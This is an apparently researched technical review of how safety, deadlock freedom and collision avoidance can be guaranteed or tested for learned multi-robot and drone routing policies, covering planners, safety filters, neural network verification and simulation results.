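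The planner LaCAM can keep a completeness guarantee even when it uses a learned policy. It searches through configurations, each of which gives the positions of all robots, and uses PIBT to generate the next configuration from each one. If the search reaches a dead end, LaCAM goes back and requires a particular robot to be in a particular cell, which forces PIBT to generate a different configuration. With enough time and memory, LaCAM tries every possibility.

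Veerapaneni and colleagues used a learned policy with CS-PIBT to propose the configurations instead. The policy affects the order in which LaCAM tries them but cannot permanently exclude any, so the guarantee holds even if the network is badly trained, but the search can become impractically slow. With five actions per robot, a configuration of 120 robots can have up to 5¹²⁰ − 1 successors, or about 7.5 × 10⁸³. The guarantee also covers only the one-shot problem, in which no new goals arrive.

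The floor plan can make arrival easier to guarantee. Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues (2018), in *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses*, assume a well-formed layout, in which robots standing at storage locations never block the others. In the worst case, the robots could travel one at a time while the rest stayed parked, so even prioritized planning can guarantee a path for every robot.

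RL-RH-PP uses prioritized planning without that reserve. It resolves conflicts only for the next 20 steps, and each new cycle starts from the robots' current positions, which may be in the middle of an aisle. A low-ranked robot can therefore still have every route blocked.

None of these guarantees sets a practical limit on how long a robot may wait. RL-RH-PP's training reward is an average over the fleet, so a policy could score well while leaving one robot stuck for a long time. Engineers could add a rule that gives top priority to any robot that has waited more than 50 steps, and the planner would then give that robot the shortest path. But if another robot had no free path, the repair routine could still make the top-ranked robot wait, because it processes robots in random order. Engineers would have to change the repair routine as well to prove a limit on waiting, and until they do,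 operators need alarms for stuck robots.

Limiting plan changes is easier, at least for a short time. A repaired plan is free of conflicts for 20 steps, so a supervising program could reject a new plan that changes too much and keep the old one. With RL-RH-PP's default settings, it could do this three times in a row before the old plan ran out. The fleet would respond more slowly to new tasks while the old plan stayed in use.

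### Vehicles that cannot stop at once

Grid shields work because it is always safe to make every robot wait. A drone or a fast car cannot stop instantly, so a shield for continuous motion has to act before a collision becomes unavoidable. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) uses such a shield, called a safety filter.

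The filter considers two vehicles at a time. Let s be their relative state, including their relative position. The value of that state is

V(s) = max min dist(s(t)),

where the minimum is the closest the vehicles come at any future time t, and the maximum is over everything the two of them could do. V(s) is therefore the closest approach if both do their best to stay apart. As long as it is at least the required safety distance, they can still avoid trouble. Once it falls below that distance, nothing they do can prevent a violation. The filter corrects the learned policy's actions to keep the pair out of such states.

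This works for two vehicles but can fail for three. Suppose B is standing on a narrow track between A and C, which are both driving toward it. A and C each need three meters to stop but have only two meters before they come too close to B. Each pair is safe on its own, since B can retreat one meter from A or from C. B cannot do both, so at least one pair will come too close.

Control theorists use the term "leaky corner" for such a state, in which every pair of vehicles looks safe but the group is not. Computing V for the whole group would reveal it, but the computation becomes impractical as the number of vehicles grows. How to find leaky corners without that computation is an open problem, according to Choi and colleagues. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners have the same limitation because they assume that a conflict involves only two aircraft. Earlier planning normally prevents conflicts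 among more than two.

Choi and colleagues train the policy to stay out of regions where several constraints could conflict. If vehicles come close anyway, another program picks the neighbor that requires the most urgent response, and the safety filter corrects the action for that pair. A filter that is too strict early in training can keep the policy from exploring, so they adjust how strongly it applies as training proceeds.

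In tests on small Crazyflie drones and simulations of dense air-taxi traffic, compared with methods without the layers, the method significantly reduced conflicts while maintaining safety and added little travel time or distance. But the proof still covers only pairs of vehicles. When three or more are close together, safety depends partly on what the network has learned, so the guarantee no longer holds for every possible network.

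### From the grid plan to moving robots

Warehouse robots can wait between moves, but they do not keep to the timing of a grid plan. In *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?*, Varambally, Li and Koenig measured how long simulated robots took for each action. Driving forward one cell took 1.25 seconds on average, and a quarter turn took 0.54 seconds. Standard MAPF ignores turning time, so it plans for a robot that drives six cells with two turns to arrive together with one that drives six cells straight, when it would actually finish about 1.1 seconds later. That delay is most of the time needed to cross a cell, and robots following a collision-free plan can collide because of it.

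To prevent this, Hönig and colleagues developed the action dependency graph, which keeps robots in their planned order even when some run late. Each planned action is a node, and arrows show which actions must finish before others can begin. Some arrows link each robot's own actions in sequence, and others link the actions of different robots. If the plan has robot i leave a cell no later than robot j starts to enter it, j may not start entering until i reports that it has left.

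In the earlier example of the one-lane aisle, the order A, B, C means that robot B may leave its bay only after A has driven out of cell (5,1). If A loses 40 seconds in the aisle, B waits longer, but the two do not collide. But B also waits if A breaks down before entering the aisle, even though the aisle is empty. The graph puts A before B, so the planner has to make a new plan to let B go first.

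As long as the arrows never form a cycle, the robots cannot deadlock while carrying out the plan. In a finite graph without cycles, at least one unfinished action does not have to wait for another, so some robot can always continue. The plan will finish if every robot eventually completes its actions. A robot that stops forever can block the robots that depend on it, but it does not cause a collision.

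The ring of four robots shows why cycles matter. If all four move at once, no two share a cell or swap places, so the usual rules of MAPF allow the move. Wang and colleagues illustrate it as a "cycle conflict", although their written definition of a collision does not include it. Hönig and colleagues point out that real robots cannot perform the move safely because it requires exact timing. In the graph, each robot's move has to wait for the next robot's, which forms a cycle. The program can detect the cycle before any robot moves, or the planner can avoid such moves.

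This guarantee covers only the steps in the plan. With a 20-step plan, it ensures that the robots can finish those 20 steps, but they may still be far from their goals. The guarantee also requires the robots to stay close to their planned paths and report correctly when they finish an action.

Many real warehouses use a simpler reservation system, according to Varambally and colleagues. Each robot follows its own shortest path and must reserve the next cell, or the next few, before moving. The first robot to request a cell usually gets it. This also prevents collisions when a robot is late or breaks down, but it leads to congestion as the floor fills up. Varambally and colleagues argue that action dependency graphs are just as robust against collisions and deadlocks. Reservations may be less robust against deadlocks than this comparison implies, because two robots that meet head-on in an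 aisle can each hold the cell the other needs, unless additional traffic rules prevent it.

A continuously replanned fleet also has to switch plans without breaking the order of passage. Hönig and colleagues first choose the actions that each robot will finish under the old plan, then add every action on which those depend, directly or indirectly. The robots carry out these actions while the planner computes a new plan from the positions where they will end up. Varambally and colleagues later found a flaw in this short, readable procedure that could leave two robots in the same cell, so the new plan would begin with a collision. They added a check that moves one of the robots on to its next action.

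Hönig and colleagues tested the original method with 50 simulated robots in an Amazon simulator. No robots collided or had to wait for the planner, although replanning took 15 seconds on average. Workstations were busy 24% of the time, compared with 9% for a method that made every robot wait until all the others had finished their current step. In a laboratory test with six physical and six simulated robots, the researchers slowed one robot and added an unexpected virtual obstacle, and there were no collisions during the several minutes it ran.

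Vehicles need to wait less when the plan uses more accurate timing. In Varambally and colleagues' simulations, with planning horizons of about 12 steps, fleets using prioritized planning completed 0.243 jobs per second when the planner ignored turning time, 0.283 when it counted a turn as a step, and 0.299 when it used measured times for all actions.

These tests used conventional planners, which compute paths many steps long. RL-RH-PP also computes such paths, so engineers could probably add an action dependency graph to it. A policy like Choe's produces only one move per robot. If the fleet has to finish that move before the policy can choose the next, the policy will work much like the method that kept workstations busy only 9% of the time.

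## Can the learned policy itself be proved safe?

Shields and dependency graphs work with any network, so they give no assurance that the network itself behaves well. That assurance requires a proof about the network, which existing tools can provide for one decision at a time if the network and the range of situations are small enough. For vehicles moving together, the attempts described below cover small teams of drones, and their claims about the trained networks depend heavily on simulation.

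### Checking one decision

In neural network verification, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a forbidden output. A program tries to prove that no input in the region leads to that output, or to find one that does (a counterexample).

Suppose a tiny network decides whether a robot enters an aisle. Its inputs are c, how full the aisle is, and w, how long the robot has waited, both scaled from 0 to 1. It has two neurons and one output:

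- h₁ = max(0, w − c)
- h₂ = max(0, w + c − 1)
- y = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.75

The robot enters if y is above zero. The function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, is common in neural networks. The engineer wants to prove that the robot never enters an aisle that is at least half full, however long it has waited. The input region is therefore c from 0.5 to 1 and w from 0 to 1, and the forbidden output is y > 0.

The cheapest method, interval bounds, passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

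- w − c lies between −1 and 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.5.
- w + c − 1 lies between −0.5 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
- y lies between 2(0) − 1 − 0.75 = −1.75 and 2(0.5) − 0 − 0.75 = 0.25.

The upper bound is above zero, so the proof fails, but the method has not found a counterexample either. The bound is loose because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and no single input produces both.

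An exact method splits the problem into cases. If w ≤ c, then h₁ is zero and y is at most −0.75. If w > c, then w is above 0.5, so both neurons are active and y = 2(w − c) − (w + c − 1) − 0.75 = w − 3c + 0.25, which is at most −0.25. The robot therefore never enters in either case.

A better bounding method avoids the split by using straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In this region, h₁ is never above (w − c + 1)/3, and h₂ is never below ⅔(w + c − 1). Substituting both into y cancels w and leaves 7/12 − 4c/3, which is at most −1/12, so the property holds.

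Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (2017), an exact method, splits a ReLU into cases only when it must. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes it, the solver temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies as it goes. In tests on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, Reluplex handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. But the problem is NP-hard, a result usually credited to the same paper, so any solver will probably fail on some networks.

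### What current tools can handle

Most leading tools now combine line-based bounds with splitting. One of them, α,β-CROWN, came first among 13 tools in the latest annual competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organizers limited each set of problems to six hours in total, enough for, say, 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The problem sets included ACAS Xu and a 16-layer image classifier, as well as vision transformers, which use the same attention mechanism as RL-RH-PP. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

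Tool developers therefore try to verify networks much larger than ACAS Xu's, but often only on narrow questions. A typical question is whether small changes to a single image can change the label the network gives it. For a fleet, the equivalent might be whether moving one robot by one cell can change which robot goes first. The answer would apply to one floor state and others close to it.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real networks run on hardware that rounds. Because of this mismatch, the competition's organizers had to create a separate category for counterexamples that missed the forbidden output by no more than 0.0001. Rounding could also change a routing network's choice when its scores are nearly tied. In the aisle example, an engineer should therefore prove that y stays below zero by more than the possible rounding error.

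Until recently, the competition's standard format could not express a property that involved the same network more than once, such as whether two robots running the same policy can choose the same cell. The version released in 2026 allows several networks in one problem.

DeepFleet's graph-floor model is a graph neural network. In the common message-passing design for such networks, each location repeatedly combines its own numbers with the sum of its neighbors'. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that no algorithm can verify all networks of this design when the graph can be arbitrarily large and the network gives one answer for the whole graph, such as whether a floor will jam.

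Sälzer and Lange's proof starts from a puzzle about tiles, each with one word on top and another below. The task is to decide whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same text in both rows. No algorithm can solve every such puzzle, because there is no limit on how long the sequence may have to be. Sälzer and Lange show how to turn a puzzle into a network that outputs zero for some graph exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could verify every network could therefore solve every puzzle, which is impossible.

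This result does not rule out verifying a warehouse policy, since a given warehouse has a fixed floor and a limited number of robots. Sälzer and Lange also prove that verification is possible if the network gives a separate answer for each location and the number of neighbors is limited. A grid cell has at most four neighbors, so after three rounds of messages the network's answer for a cell can depend on only 25 cells, including itself, however large the floor is. A proof about such a network could hold for every warehouse with this kind of grid. RL-RH-PP is less suited to such a proof because its attention layers relate every robot to every other robot. For both kinds of network, the practical obstacle is computing time.

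### From one decision to a running fleet

Even if the engineer has proved that no robot ever enters an aisle that is at least half full, the fleet can still jam. If fifty robots find the same aisle a third full at the same moment, the network may send them all in, and each decision satisfies the property.

A proof about the running fleet has to cover the whole loop, in which the network's output goes to a planner or shield, the vehicles move, and their new positions become the network's next input. One approach is to compute a region that contains every state the fleet could reach after one cycle, then use that region as the starting point for the next. The computed region is usually somewhat larger than necessary, and the excess compounds. If each cycle made the region 10% wider than necessary, after 20 cycles it would be almost seven times as wide as necessary.

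The planner adds to the difficulty. Tools for verifying neural networks handle sums and functions like ReLU, but a proof about RL-RH-PP would also have to cover its search program and randomized repair routine.

Checking every state individually is infeasible for a large fleet. Five robots can stand on a 20-by-20 grid in about 10¹³ ways, and seven robots in about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. For 120 robots on a floor of 1,000 cells, there are more than 10³⁵⁶ arrangements, not counting the robots' goals.

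Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, accept a weaker guarantee based on sampling. They train a network to estimate which starting states are safe, run the learned controller from a random sample of those states, and adjust the estimate for the failures they find. The result is a statement that, with confidence 1 − β, at least a share 1 − ε of the accepted starting states are safe. If none of n sampled runs fails, the condition is

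(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β.

By this formula, 6,905 runs without a failure are enough to claim with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of starting states are safe. The number of runs is the same for any fleet size, which is a major advantage. But the remaining 0.1% could include the most crowded states, and the claim applies only if real starting states resemble the sampled ones.

### Replacing the network with decision trees

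Another approach is to copy the network into a simpler form and verify the copy. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies this approach to simulated drones. Teams of three, five or seven drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and it sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within eight cells. An episode ends after 200 steps or when the team has found all the targets.

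The copy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Farooq and Iqbal turned each drone's raw observations into 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target, the number of drones in range and the messages received. They then trained a tree for each drone on 100,000 of the network's decisions. A typical tree was 15 questions deep and contained about 1,800 questions.

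On decisions kept out of training, the five-drone trees chose the same action as the network 97.9% of the time, a share called fidelity. Fidelity was 78.2% when the trees had only the raw observations, and about 85% when they copied policies that exchange continuous numbers instead of a fixed set of messages. A company that wants to verify a policy might therefore do well to choose an easily copied design before training it.

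The next step translates the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely an event is by exploring the states a model can reach. PRISM needs whole numbers, so a question such as "is the distance at most 3.5?" becomes "is the squared distance at most 12?" To allow for errors in the tree, the model takes the tree's action most of the time and a different, random action the rest of the time.

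Even so, the full team has too many states. Farooq and Iqbal therefore model two drones at a time and represent the others by their average behavior in 1,000 recorded runs. They add up the results using the union bound:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide),

where the sum runs over all pairs. This holds even if the collisions are related, because counting an overlap twice can only make the sum larger. With three drones, PRISM could also check the whole team directly. It gave a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from the pairs.

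With five drones, the tree model met 16 of 18 required properties, including all five safety limits. Under this model, the chance of a collision in an episode was 0.3% and the chance of deadlock was 0.8%. It failed two performance requirements because the drones did not find all three targets often enough and did not divide up their roles as clearly as required.

Farooq and Iqbal ran the original policies for 10,000 simulated episodes to check whether the results also hold for the networks. The table gives the six comparisons they published, with the paper's 95% margin of error in the last column.

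| Property | Requirement | Tree model | Original networks | Difference (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Minimum separation kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| At least one target found | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| All targets found | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | 0.98 |
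| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | 0.68 |

The paper states that the safety differences fall within their confidence intervals, but all six differences are larger than the margins printed beside them. The trees therefore seem to behave slightly differently from the networks. The networks did better in each case, so the trees underestimated their safety, but the method doesn't guarantee that this will always happen. The published comparisons also leave out deadlock, which is probably the property a warehouse operator would most want to check.

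### How well the calculation holds up

At 97.9% fidelity, five drones would choose about 21 actions that differ from the trees' choices over a full episode of 200 steps, and one wrong move next to another drone can be enough to cause a collision. Seven drones would choose about 29 differing actions at the same fidelity, but the seven-drone trees actually had a fidelity of 96.8%, which gives about 45.

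Farooq and Iqbal prove a worst-case bound on the effect of these differences. If the tree disagrees with the network on a share ε of decisions, the network's chance of a bad event over H steps is at most the tree's chance plus Hε. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the added term is 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative, as they acknowledge.

The evidence that the networks are safe therefore comes from the simulation, which tested them directly. The tree model can still help, for example by showing which situations lead to collisions or by recalculating the risk for different starting positions. But PRISM exhaustively searches only the tree model, not the networks themselves.

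The disagreements were also concentrated where the drones were crowded. About 68% occurred when a drone had at least three others within range. Only 7% occurred when another drone was within two cells, which may explain why the collision figures matched so well. On a warehouse floor, most robots have several others nearby, so the trees might copy the network less accurately there.

A second problem is how the model represents the other drones. For seven drones, the 21 pairs have a combined collision bound of 0.41%, close to the 0.38% found in simulation. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that each pair's figure could be off by 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 points for all 21 pairs. Adding this error to the bound gives 2.09%, more than twice the 1% limit, although they write that the total would remain well below it.

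This estimate may be too pessimistic. The 0.08 figure appears to come from a test in which halving the recorded data changed the whole team's collision probability by that amount. It is larger than any single pair's collision probability, which is at most 0.042%. If it already applies to the team, it does not need to be multiplied by 21, and the total would be about 0.49%. But a change seen in one test is not a worst case, so neither total is a proven limit.

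The source of the 1% limit is also doubtful. Farooq and Iqbal cite a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular, which they say requires unmanned aircraft to have less than a 1% probability of coming too close. The current edition, *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), contains no such limit. It gives pilots non-binding advice on spotting and avoiding other aircraft, and mentions unmanned aircraft only as traffic to watch for. The paper's reference list dates the circular to 1983, and the FAA's summary of that edition describes a similar purpose. The 1% limit is best treated as the researchers' own choice.

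A limit of 1% collision risk per episode would be loose for a working fleet. If each step took one second, a fleet running around the clock would complete 432 episodes of 200 steps a day. At 1% risk per episode, it would have about four collisions a day, and even at 0.3% it would have more than one.

The union bound also becomes useless for large fleets because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of vehicles. At 0.03% per pair, eight vehicles have 28 pairs and a bound of 0.84%. Ten vehicles have 45 pairs and a bound of 1.35%, which is above the limit. One hundred vehicles have 4,950 pairs and a bound of 148.5%, which gives no information about the actual risk because no probability can exceed 100%. To keep the bound for 100 vehicles below 1%, the average risk per pair would have to be below about two in a million.

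Vehicles at opposite ends of a large warehouse rarely meet, so many pairs would have a much lower risk than 0.03%. Farooq and Iqbal suggest checking nearby groups together and combining the results, but they have not yet done so. Their method took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven, or about 11 minutes per pair in the larger team. At that rate, 4,950 pairs would take about 37 days on one computer, though separate computers could share the work. (The paper's own formula for running time, 3.8N^2.9 minutes, does not match these measurements. It gives almost seven hours for five drones.)

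Finally, the results assume that drones start at random positions across the grid and, according to the paper, do not cover clustered starts. A warehouse planner often begins a cycle with dozens of robots around the same workstation, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis for clustered starts.

### Training the safety filter into the policy

A different approach trains the network to behave safely without a safety filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) starts with a filter that corrects the actions of all vehicles together. In the paper's tests, this correction took 16.9 milliseconds for 20 vehicles, about a third of the time available for each control step. The trained policy took 0.6 milliseconds per vehicle, regardless of team size.

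The filter uses a quantity h, the distance between a vehicle and an obstacle or another vehicle, minus the distance needed to avoid contact and an extra safety margin ρ. A collision requires h to fall below −ρ. The filter enforces the rule

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a constant. A vehicle may therefore approach an obstacle only at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. With α = 3 per second, it may close a 40-centimeter gap at 1.2 meters per second, but a 10-centimeter gap at only 0.3.

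A policy trained with the filter on can fail badly if the filter is simply switched off afterward. In the hardest test setting, one such policy, trained by a standard method, collided in 98% of episodes without the filter. During training, the filter had corrected the policy's dangerous actions, so the policy did not learn to avoid them. The filter had also prevented near-collisions, so the training data contained too few examples of recovering from them.

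Gadipudi and colleagues address both problems. The policy learns only from the corrected actions that the vehicles carried out. The researchers also generate artificial states in which vehicles are about to hit something, run the filter on those states, and train the policy to copy its output. They call this second part filter distillation.

They then prove how the remaining errors affect safety. Let ν be the amount by which the policy breaks the speed rule at a given step. After one control step of length Δt,

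h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h(now) − Δt ν.

If ν never exceeds some value m, and the vehicle starts outside the safety margin, then h never falls below −m/α. For example, if α = 3 and the policy always breaks the rule by 0.15 meters per second, the vehicle can enter the margin by at most 5 centimeters. At that depth, the rule requires the vehicle to back away at 0.15 meters per second, so a vehicle that falls short by that amount stands still instead of going deeper.

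With the 7.5-centimeter obstacle margin used in the experiments, an error that always stays below 0.225 meters per second cannot cause a collision with an obstacle. For collisions between vehicles, the proof divides responsibility equally between the two vehicles involved. If each vehicle keeps its own share of the error below 0.3 meters per second, no two vehicles collide, however many there are. Each share depends only on what one vehicle senses and does, so an engineer could, in principle, prove a property of one network and obtain a guarantee for the whole fleet without enumerating pairs of vehicles or their joint states.

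Nobody has yet completed that proof for these policies. It would require showing that the error stays below the limit for every possible input, which is again a neural network verification problem. Gadipudi and colleagues instead measured the error on sampled states and derived a probability:

P(collision at a given step) ≤ C · E[ν²] / (αρ)².

The bound applies to one obstacle, wall or pair at a time. E[ν²] is the average squared error on the training states, and C allows for the policy encountering difficult states more often in use than in training. For one policy tested with five vehicles and four obstacles, the typical error was 0.05 meters per second. With the highest C measured for obstacles and walls, 0.83, the bound is about 4% per step. Summed over time, it passes 100% after 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds. In simulation, collisions occurred in only 0.7% of episodes, so the bound is valid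 but far too loose to be useful.

The proof also assumes that vehicles can change velocity instantly. For vehicles with limited acceleration, a weaker version of the proof holds, but its allowance for the time between control steps can use up most of the safety margin. The researchers therefore rely on tests for these vehicles. As with a shield, vehicles that avoid every collision may still never reach their destinations.

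Policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three vehicles. Policies trained with three vehicles also had no collisions when they controlled up to eight without further training. With 20 vehicles at random positions, 3.3% of episodes had a collision, and with 16 vehicles that all had to cross the center of the area, 7% did. Without filter distillation, every episode of the 16-vehicle test had a collision.

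Gadipudi and colleagues also flew groups of three or five small Crazyflie drones in a laboratory, with cameras supplying their positions. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the remaining flight, two drones touched in a narrow opening. The drones had followed their commands accurately, so the researchers attribute the contact to the policy.

A warehouse has less reason to remove its shield, because checking moves on a grid takes little computation. Filter distillation could still help there if it produced a policy that rarely needed correction, with the shield kept for cases that training missed.

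## What do tests in simulation show?

Most of the evidence about learned routing policies comes from simulation, because proofs cover so little of a running fleet. Engineers can simulate a jam without disrupting a real fleet and replay it as often as they like. Simulations are good for comparing the throughput of different planners under the same conditions. They give much weaker evidence about rare failures, mainly because researchers run too few simulations.

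### RL-RH-PP against its rivals

Zheng and colleagues tested RL-RH-PP, in which a network ranks the robots for a conventional planner, on two simulated floors. Obstacles cover 15.3% of the Amazon-style map and 56.6% of the Symbotic-style map. They trained a separate network for each map and fleet size, then ran it for 800 steps from each of 16 combinations of starting positions and tasks.

The reported throughput gain averages 25% over the same planner using random priority orders. This figure measures what the network adds to that planner, not the gain over the best existing method. The average combines results as different as a 3% gain with five candidate orders and 80 robots on the Amazon-style map, and an 80% gain with a single order and 120 robots on the Symbotic-style map.

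The table gives the number of tasks each robot completed in 800 steps. The learned and random versions both try five orders per cycle.

| Map | Robots | Random orders | Learned orders | Farthest first | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-style | 80 | 30.85 | 31.80 | 27.23 | 29.70 (WPPL) |
| Amazon-style | 100 | 25.92 | 28.84 | 20.89 | 26.60 (WPPL) |
| Amazon-style | 120 | 21.74 | 25.56 | 17.66 | 23.59 (WPPL) |
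| Symbotic-style | 80 | 16.51 | 18.38 | 17.33 | 20.83 (RH-PBS) |
| Symbotic-style | 100 | 11.39 | 15.38 | 14.01 | 14.04 (RH-PBS) |
| Symbotic-style | 120 | 8.21 | 11.31 | 9.88 | 10.05 (WPPL) |

WPPL, which won a 2023 robot-routing competition, makes a quick plan with PIBT and uses the remaining time to improve it. RH-PBS searches for a good priority order by choosing which robot goes first whenever two paths conflict. On the Symbotic-style map, RH-PBS beat RL-RH-PP with 80 robots but fell sharply to 1.76 tasks per robot with 120.

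"Farthest first" is a one-line rule that gives the highest priority to the robot with the longest way to go. Although it produces only one priority order, it beat five random orders at every fleet size on the Symbotic-style map. When the network was also limited to one order, it completed 13.29 tasks per robot with 100 robots, compared with 14.01 for the rule. Results varied so much between runs that this difference may be due to chance, and the network was ahead with 80 and 120 robots. On the Amazon-style map, the rule did much worse than the network.

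An operator can choose the fleet size and planning horizon, so it is fairer to compare each method at its best setting, as Zheng and colleagues also did. On the Amazon-style map, RL-RH-PP completed 3,364 tasks, about 6% more than the 3,170 completed by its best rival, the random-order planner with a 30-step horizon. With 120 robots, extending the horizon from 20 to 30 steps raised the random-order planner's total from about 2,610 tasks to 3,170. The network with a 20-step horizon completed about 3,070. Planning ten steps further ahead helped the random-order planner more than learned orders did, but it takes more computing time. The random-order planner already needed 0.95 seconds per cycle at 20 steps, and the paper gives no running times for 30.

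On the Symbotic-style map, RL-RH-PP's best total was 1,740 tasks, about 4% more than RH-PBS's best of 1,666. But RL-RH-PP used 100 robots to reach that total, 25% more than the 80 that RH-PBS used.

If the published margins are standard deviations over 16 runs, the Amazon-style difference is more than eight times its standard error, which is very unlikely to be chance, and the Symbotic-style difference is less than three times its standard error. Both comparisons use the same runs to choose the best settings and to score them, which makes every method look slightly better than it is.

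### Other densities and layouts

For the best-setting results, Zheng and colleagues also tested whether each map's network, trained with 120 robots and a 20-step horizon, would transfer to other fleet sizes and horizons without retraining. On the Amazon-style map, RH-PBS was slightly better with few robots, and RL-RH-PP was better when the floor was crowded. On the Symbotic-style map, adding robots reduced total throughput for every method. Even with a network trained for each fleet size, 120 robots completed about 1,360 tasks there, compared with 1,470 for 80 robots.

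The researchers also tested four variants of the Symbotic-style layout: one with shorter aisles, one with longer aisles, one with the inbound and outbound docks swapped, and one with the two kinds of dock mixed along the edge. The network beat random orders on all four, with the largest gains for longer aisles and mixed docks. It also beat RH-PBS by a wide margin, but this test used 120 robots, the fleet size at which RH-PBS had already collapsed on the original layout.

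All four variants have the same outer dimensions as the original. The network stores learned numbers for each position on the map, so it cannot run on a floor of a different size. A company with a larger building would have to train a new network. Training took about four days for 120 robots on one graphics processor.

### From a hundred agents to 20,000

Choe's policy applies the same small network at every location, so it can run on a map of any size. Choe trained one version on warehouse and sorting floors and another on random maps, street maps and pairs of open areas joined by a narrow passage. Each version learned from 128 small maps, each with 64 to 160 agents. Choe then ran both on much larger maps without retraining.

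| Test | Agents | Steps | Rival | Choe's throughput against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 small random maps | 8 to 64 | 256 | Rolling-horizon planner | 1% to 5% lower |
| One 64×64 random map | 600 | 256 | SILLM | 6% lower |
| Large warehouse | 10,000 | 3,200 | WPPL | 1% lower |
| Large sorting floor | 10,000 | 3,200 | WPPL | about equal |
| Random map, 20% obstacles | 10,000 | 2,500 | A planner based on LaCAM | 4% higher |
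| Streets of Berlin and Paris | 10,000 | 2,500 | SILLM | 10% and 7% higher |
| Random map, 20% obstacles | 20,000 | 2,500 | SILLM | 32% lower to 13% higher |

The range in the last row depends on computing time. Choe's policy adjusts the agents' choices in repeated rounds until few pick the same cell. With 288 rounds in each of two passes, 20,000 agents completed 32.6 goals per step, and each step took 23 milliseconds to compute. That is fewer than the 47.5 goals per step that 10,000 agents completed on a map of the same size and obstacle density. With 4,608 rounds and a second chance for agents whose moves the simulator had canceled, the 20,000 agents completed 54.1 goals per step, but each step took 301 milliseconds.

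The policy can fail abruptly as a floor fills up. On a small warehouse map of 33 by 57 cells, Choe measured the throughput of the policy and of OnlineGGO, the system that learns penalties for stretches of floor. Choe also measured the largest group of agents linked by competition for the same cells.

| Agents | Choe's policy, goals per step | OnlineGGO, goals per step | Largest competing group |
|---|---|---|---|
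| 700 | 9.50 | 7.97 | 50 |
| 800 | 4.49 | 7.37 | 315 |
| 900 | 2.07 | 6.64 | 456 |
| 1,000 | 1.12 | 5.59 | 676 |

Increasing the fleet from 700 to 800 agents more than halved the throughput of Choe's policy, while OnlineGGO's fell by 8%. During training, the largest competing group had about four agents, and Choe hypothesizes that a fixed number of rounds cannot settle the competition in a group of hundreds. More rounds helped, but even 4,608 raised throughput with 800 agents only to 6.86. A test that stopped at 700 agents would have made Choe's policy look like the better choice, so engineers should test well above the largest fleet they plan to run.

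The kind of layout also affects performance, in ways that are hard to predict. The version trained on warehouse and sorting floors completed 7.2 goals per step on the Berlin map, while the other version completed 33.0. The two versions did equally well on a random map with 10% obstacles, even though that map also looks nothing like a warehouse.

Some agents can also make no progress even when throughput is high. On the Berlin map, where the policy beat every rival, 0.63% of agents, or about 63 in each 10,000-agent run, did not complete a single task in 2,500 steps. Most of them were in livelock, meaning they kept moving without reaching their goals. On the large warehouse map, every agent completed at least six tasks, and the longest any agent stood still was 207 steps.

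### Searching for the worst case

Random tests mostly produce ordinary situations. In adversarial testing, a program instead searches for small changes to a problem that make the network fail. *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the "attacker" need not be a malicious person, and uses the word for any method of generating problems on which the network does poorly.

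One extra stop can change the best route completely, so testers cannot assume that a small change leaves the correct answer the same, as they usually do for images when the change is too small to see. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses "sound" perturbations, which are changes that still let the tester prove what the correct answer is. To be practical, the proof must not require solving the new problem from scratch.

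One of their examples is the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Suppose a tester knows the best route and adds a stop Z. Visiting Z between stops A and B adds

detour(A, B) = d(A, Z) + d(Z, B) − d(A, B),

where d is the distance between two stops. Let P and Q be neighbors on the old route. If the detour between P and Q is smaller than between any other pair of stops, then the new best route is the old one with Z inserted between them.

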